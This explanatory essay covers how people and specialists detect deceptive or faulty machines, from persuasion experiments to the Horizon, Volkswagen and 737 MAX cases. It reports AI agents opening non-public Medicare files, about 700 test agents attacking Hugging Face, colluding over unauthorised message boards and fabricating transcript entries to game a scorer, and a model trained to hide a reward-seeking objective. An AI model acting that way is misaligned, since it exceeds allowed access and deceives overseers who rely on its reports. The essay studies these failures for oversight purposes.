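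In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with human persuaders. Participants took a quiz and earned money for right answers while chatting with a persuader that tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The human persuaders also earned a bonus for succeeding. The model was more persuasive than the humans at both tasks. Quiz takers earned more when it steered them towards right answers and less when it steered them towards wrong ones.

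Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants with hidden aims could influence people's decisions. Participants discussed purchases and emotional problems with one of three assistants and rated their options before and after. One assistant tried to help, another covertly tried to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same covert aim and a set of psychological tactics. Participants moved towards the harmful options much more often with either manipulative assistant than with the helpful one, and the tactics added little. A company might therefore be able to bias its chatbot just by instructing it to pursue a goal, without a sophisticated theory of persuasion.

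Participants in Sabour's experiment did not know that the system had a hidden aim, but their choices were hypothetical, so they lost nothing by choosing badly. People spending their own money might have compared prices or asked a friend. Schoenegger's quiz takers did have money at stake, and the model still misled them, but a few cents per question may not have been enough to make them very careful.

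### Lies that a machine has rewritten

A liar can also use a language model to improve a story. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) reported how well people and the model Llama 3.3 could disguise true and invented written accounts of personal experiences. A computer program trained to tell the two apart was right about 78% of the time. The researchers chose accounts that the program had classified correctly and confidently, then asked the people and the model to rewrite true ones to seem false and false ones to seem true. Each rewriter had to preserve the meaning and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each.

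| Goal | People succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People changed their wording in opposite directions depending on the goal, using, for example, fewer words about thinking to make a lie seem true and more to make a truth seem false. This suggests that they know something about what lies sound like, even though they are poor at catching them. The language model made nearly everything sound truthful, even when told to do the opposite. Paraphrasing alone had some of the same effect. When the researchers asked the model for a paraphrase and didn't mention deception, 35% of the lies passed after one attempt, compared with 54% when they asked it to make the lies sound true.

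This resembles the case in which trustworthy and untrustworthy machines are equally likely to have a given manner. If 80% of statements are true, a "true" verdict from a program that correctly classifies 78% of truths and 78% of lies should raise confidence in a statement from 80% to about 93%. If a language model has paraphrased every true statement and disguised every lie, the program would label about 99% of the truths and 91% of the lies as true, based on the rates in this experiment. A "true" verdict should then raise confidence only to about 81%.

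No human judged whether the rewritten statements were lies, so the experiment does not show that people would be fooled. Separate raters judged only whether each text followed from a summary of the original. People may not use the same cues as the program. They also do only slightly better than chance with ordinary lies, so their accuracy has less room to fall than the program's. Machine rewriting may therefore reduce the accuracy of automated lie detectors more than that of human judges.

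### Comparing human and machine liars

None of these experiments asked the same people to judge deception by humans and by machines under equal conditions. That comparison would most directly test whether people are worse at recognising untrustworthy machines than untrustworthy people. The humans and machines would have to have access to the facts, make true and false statements on the same subjects, and have the same opportunity to prepare. Judges would need to know equally little about each source, and researchers would have to measure how often judges believed a source separately from how well they distinguished its true statements from its false ones.

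That separation matters because a source can be more persuasive without its lies being harder to tell from its truths. Suppose people believe 61% of a person's truths and 53% of that person's lies, but 81% of a machine's truths and 73% of its lies. People believe many more of the machine's lies because they find it more believable in general, but in both cases they believe eight percentage points more truths than lies. Schoenegger's results fit this pattern, because the model was more persuasive than people whether or not it was steering participants towards the truth.

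An earlier experiment by Giovanni Spitale and colleagues (2023) came close to making the missing comparison. The same participants judged true and false tweets about topics such as vaccines, some written by people and others by the language model GPT-3. They recognised true tweets as true more often when the model had written them, and false tweets as false slightly less often. But the people who wrote the false tweets may have believed them, and readers could judge the claims by what they already knew. The experiment therefore tested how well people recognise false claims, but not how well they recognise a source that is lying.

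The *Science* experiment by Cheng and colleagues labeled the same text as written by either a person or a machine, so it can show whether believing that the author is a machine changes how people respond. Because a machine wrote all the replies, the experiment cannot show whether human flatterers give themselves away in ways that machines do not.

### What protects people

People reject some false claims from machines. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish students one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. The accurate conversation scored 5.3 out of 7 for credibility. One that made moderately pseudoscientific claims, for example that exercise "detoxifies the brain", scored 3.7, and one that described muscles giving off electromagnetic fields scored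 3.4. All three were similar in style and length, so the students must have responded to the content, as Mercier would predict.

The students were only mildly sceptical of the two false conversations, rating both a little below the middle of the scale. The difference between those ratings was small enough to be due to chance, and the students' willingness to share the conversations did not differ detectably either. Students who were more aware that their own beliefs about health could be wrong rated the false conversations lower but did not doubt the accurate one more. Only 33 students read each conversation, so the strength of that link is very uncertain. The false claims were also fairly crude. A plausible error about two medicines would be harder to catch because, as Kubsch accepts, checking content requires some relevant knowledge.

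General warnings seem to help less. Rządeczka and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which warning people that an AI might have written a text lowered their trust in the text but did not significantly improve their ability to tell which texts the AI wrote. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring a flattering chatbot once they noticed the flattery, much as they lose trust in an insincere friend, but leave this for later research.

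People have done better when a second model argues against the first and they can check the evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The human judges could not read the story, but they could see which quotations really came from it. They chose the right answer much more often than people who saw no arguments, and more often than people who heard from only one model. The judges benefited from the debate even though one of the two models always argued for a wrong answer.

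The questions came from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used, but Wen's readers had the whole passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. They had only three minutes to search several thousand words, and nobody argued for the opposing answer. Someone who asks one chatbot about two medicines is in a similar position unless they read the manufacturer's leaflet or ask a pharmacist.

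## Records of systems in use and tests by specialists

Wen and colleagues could count their readers' mistakes because they already knew which answers were false. When a system is in everyday use, somebody first has to find out which of its answers are false, and the people who know may have reasons to keep quiet. Inquiry reports and court judgments show who knew about a fault, who did not, and how it became known. Three of the best documented cases predate modern AI.

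### The Post Office's Horizon software

Horizon is the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. It sometimes showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts when no money was missing. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches liable for these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 700 people in these prosecutions.

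The people who built and sold Horizon knew more about it than the people who used it. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that it could produce false data (quoted in TechMarketView, 2025). He was also satisfied that a number of senior Post Office employees knew of the system's errors or should have known (Law Gazette). He found that they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when they prosecuted (RTÉ, *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

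A sub-postmaster saw only a figure that did not match the cash. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, phoned for help 91 times. He represented himself when the Post Office sued him. In 2007 the High Court ruled that the losses were real and that he had to repay them. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence otherwise. Fujitsu's error logs contained such evidence, but defendants did not have them.

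Even a reliable computer may not deserve that presumption in a disputed case. Suppose 10,000 branches each draw up 50 weekly accounts a year, and that of those 500,000 accounts, 50 show a false shortfall because of software errors and another 50 show a real one because staff stole money. The accounts would be right 99.99% of the time, but half of the 100 shortfalls would be false. A court that relied on the system's overall accuracy would be far too confident in the accounts that lead to prosecutions.

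The truth came out because sub-postmasters found one another. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009, and 555 people later sued the Post Office together. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. It took longer to work out who had known what. By the time the inquiry published its first volume in 2025, it had held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed over 270,000 documents, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

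Horizon is a difficult case for the view that institutions can judge experts and machines for people who cannot. Many sub-postmasters rightly suspected the system because they knew their own tills. The courts relied on a rule of evidence, and the organisation best placed to correct the courts was prosecuting the sub-postmasters.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen deliberately installed software in its diesel cars that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors had engineers design the software from about 2006. Regulators did not know about it, and neither did buyers, who had no way to measure nitrogen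 oxides while driving.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported road tests of three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They were not looking for fraud. A BMW mostly stayed within the US emissions limit, but one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California regulator's laboratory.

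Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. The regulator tested them again, found that they still polluted too much, and would not approve the next year's models without an explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told the regulator about the software, against instructions from supervisors, and the company formally admitted it the following month. In most cases where people remember discovering a lie, they also did so through physical evidence, third parties or a confession.

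Regulators could not have caught Volkswagen by repeating their standard test, because the company had written the software to pass it. This shows the limit of the claim that machines are easier to inspect than people. But the case also supports part of that claim, because researchers exposed the difference between the cars' behavior in the test and in ordinary driving by measuring them on the road, without reading any of the software or questioning anyone at the company.

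### A flight control missing from the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight that crashed into the sea near Jakarta in October 2018, killing 189 people, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

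A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

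Airline pilots therefore encountered MCAS without knowing that it existed. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft and regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS used. Indonesian investigators found that this crew's log entry left out important symptoms and did not record how they had solved the problem, so the pilots the next morning could not learn from their experience.

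Boeing told airlines about MCAS by name about two weeks after the first 737 MAX crash. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate a year later. The specialists had correctly recognised that the aircraft was untrustworthy, but passengers could not have known this because they had only the airline's name and the regulator's approval to go by.

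### Invented citations in court

Some chatbot errors are far easier to expose. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York injury case, two lawyers submitted a brief containing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such episodes, reports that they stood by the decisions when challenged and handed in purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly for persisting. His opinion records that one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the chatbot answered that it was and that legal databases contained it.

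The airline's lawyers discovered the problem when they looked for the decisions and could not find them. The lawyer who used ChatGPT could have looked too, but he believed that it could not make up cases. He asked the chatbot to confirm its own answers, so he wrongly trusted its honesty as much as its competence.

Later lawyers had less excuse, because the case was famous. Yet Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's count at 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them written in 2025. The total had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The latest figure, from a company blog, Vaquill (2026), is 2,184 cases as of 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. By either 2026 figure, the database has grown by about five cases a day since the end of 2025.

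That growth could mean more lawyers and litigants are using chatbots, users check no more carefully than before, or judges have learned to look for these errors. Charlotin may also be adding older decisions as he finds them. Laboratory findings on automation bias make careless checking plausible, but a busy lawyer might just as easily have failed to check a junior colleague's work.

Charlotin counts cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out mere allegations by an opponent. His categories include misrepresented decisions as well as invented ones. Misrepresented decisions are harder to catch because a reader has to open and understand them, whereas a failed search is enough to expose an invented one.

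### The Medicare portal

A lawyer can read what a chatbot has written, but in June 2026 an AI agent acted without the knowledge of the people affected. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was evaluating this one and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal held aggregated figures rather than individual medical histories, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

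Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare's payments.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old runs | 54 |
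| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

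Nobody, including OpenAI, seems to have known about the breach for about the first 54 days. The government's systems had not detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

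The usual idea of information asymmetry therefore fits only the second stage of the case. In the first stage, the information was in OpenAI's logs, but no person had read it. The company found it by searching records of billions of runs. No employer could search an employee's past that way, but such a search is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

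OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days because, Kwon said, it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He said the company had since learned to report even partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he began the hearing with an apology and said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By then it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

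### What outsiders could learn from logs

OpenAI had started that review after a more serious incident. In July 2026, agents it was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a model it had kept for internal research, and says the agents acted under reduced safeguards and against the goals of their assigned tasks. It then let three outside researchers examine the records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

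In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could establish in six days at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers read transcripts that included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The reasoning also showed that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

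Investigators of human wrongdoing never get a running account of a person's thoughts. Fujitsu's employees, for example, left emails but no such record. An agent's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour, but in this case it was detailed enough for outsiders to infer a motive that nobody could have known by watching from Hugging Face's side.

To estimate how much they had missed, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. From this they judged that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Because the sample was small, the estimate could be off by about six percentage points either way. It also does not cover messages sent elsewhere, which appeared from their searches to be a small minority.

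The agents wrongly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to alter them. About 7% of the transcripts contained fabricated entries. All the fabrications the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out undetected ones, since a sufficiently skilful alteration would leave no trace in the transcript.

There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read them and report back. One of these analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.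 Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Their position was like that of someone who asks one chatbot to check another, except that they could spot-check the original records.

OpenAI decided what the outside researchers could examine, limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers state that no unmarked redaction mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected how they handled the drafting and redactions. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, of which the researchers used about $400,000.

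The investigation's agreed scope excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). It also excluded earlier incidents during training, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that they are relevant to what the company knew. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of whether the company should have foreseen it.

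### Searching a model for a hidden objective

The investigators at OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. It is harder to tell whether a model that has caused no visible trouble has an objective its maker did not intend. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether specialists could do this.

The researchers first built a model with a known fault. They used invented documents to teach it that the reward models used in training have odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it does not belong. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained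 it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams that did not know the objective then examined the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all of them found the objective. They used several methods, including searching the training data, testing the model with unusual prompts and analysing its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

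We would expect this result if specialists with deep access can see what users cannot, but the comparison depends on one team. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The training data also contained documents describing the preferences that the model exploited, which a company would not have if it had accidentally trained a model to flatter its users.

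The result is nevertheless discouraging for ordinary users. The specialists on the fourth team were looking for a hidden objective and did not find it through conversation alone. Someone who asks a chatbot about two medicines has the same kind of access, much less time and usually no suspicion. Some models can also recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

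### Checking a deception detector

Specialists would rely less on a model's behaviour if they could detect deception from its internal activity. Several groups have built detectors to do this, but to test them they need examples of models known to be deceiving and models known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples do not yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most.

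They use the term strategic deception for cases where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They contrast it with simpler kinds of deception found in animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. To tell whether the dog is trying to mislead its owner, an observer would have to see whether it changes its approach when the owner looks sceptical.

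Researchers face the same uncertainty with models. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice may have learned only a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe something false. A detector that caught this model every time might still miss one that planned its deceptions, because the two models could work quite differently inside. The detection method that Wen and colleagues tried on flawed programs failed in a similar way.

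Psychologists can ask volunteers to lie, but a model that researchers instruct to play a deceptive character may be acting out a fiction without intending to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case its false statement would be closer to an honest mistake than to a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. Researchers could look for statements that a model treats as false, regardless of its intentions. They could use the model's written reasoning to label examples, which the paper considers sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They could also collect deceptions that arise without prompting. Smith and colleagues think all three are worth doing, but that none is enough alone. Although their argument does not show that detectors fail, it does show that a high score on today's examples is not yet a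 reason to trust a detector's result on a system that someone is seriously worried about.

Flattery is easier to study because researchers can measure it in a model's answers, as Cheng and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues leave it out of their definition for this reason.

### Audits and disclosure

Specialists' findings help other people only if someone publishes them. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish basic facts, such as which models were involved and what safeguards were active. It also wants them to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests doing shorter ones first.

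Developers currently decide for themselves which incidents to report. According to Fortune, agents had earlier used a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who studied it took this as a sign that staff had noticed and shut the agents down. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI said the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already documented, and that the industry has no standard for reporting cases that do not look like security incidents.

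Australia may make AI safety reporting mandatory. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI Medicare breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings.

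A deadline for reporting would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the 54 days before the discovery, when the company had nothing to report. A strict deadline could discourage a company from searching its logs, unless the law also required it to search them or gave outsiders the right to do so. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said of unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked." Outsiders would need to examine that search to judge how informative the statement is.

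### Cases that nobody discovered

These cases are known only because someone discovered them, so they are a poor guide to how common such faults are. Suppose 100 systems have serious faults, and the resulting errors are easy to check in 20 of them and hard to check in the other 80. If people discover 90% of the easy cases (18) and 5% of the hard ones (four), easy cases will make up about 82% of the known cases but only 20% of the total.

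Invented citations may be prominent because a missing court decision is easy to detect. A wrong answer about medicines leaves no comparable evidence, so a shortage of recorded cases would not show that such answers are rare. The famous older cases are also unusual. Volkswagen sold millions of cars that outsiders could test, and two crashes of a new aircraft within five months forced governments to investigate. A chatbot that gave slightly biased advice to each of its users might never produce a comparable event.

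The records also lack the totals needed to calculate failure rates. Charlotin's database gives the number of decisions about invented material but not the number of court filings that people wrote with AI. These cases do not show that people judge machines worse than they judge one another. The Post Office's managers misled the courts about Horizon, and Volkswagen's misled regulators about its engines, so people misjudged both the machines and the humans who vouched for them.

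To measure a rate, someone would have to check a random sample, whether or not anything looked suspicious. If auditors drew 1,000 court filings at random and found invented citations in ten, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.5% and 1.8%. They could do much of that work with a legal database. To check a sample of a chatbot's answers about medicines, they would need pharmacists to review each one and the chatbot's maker to hand over the conversations.
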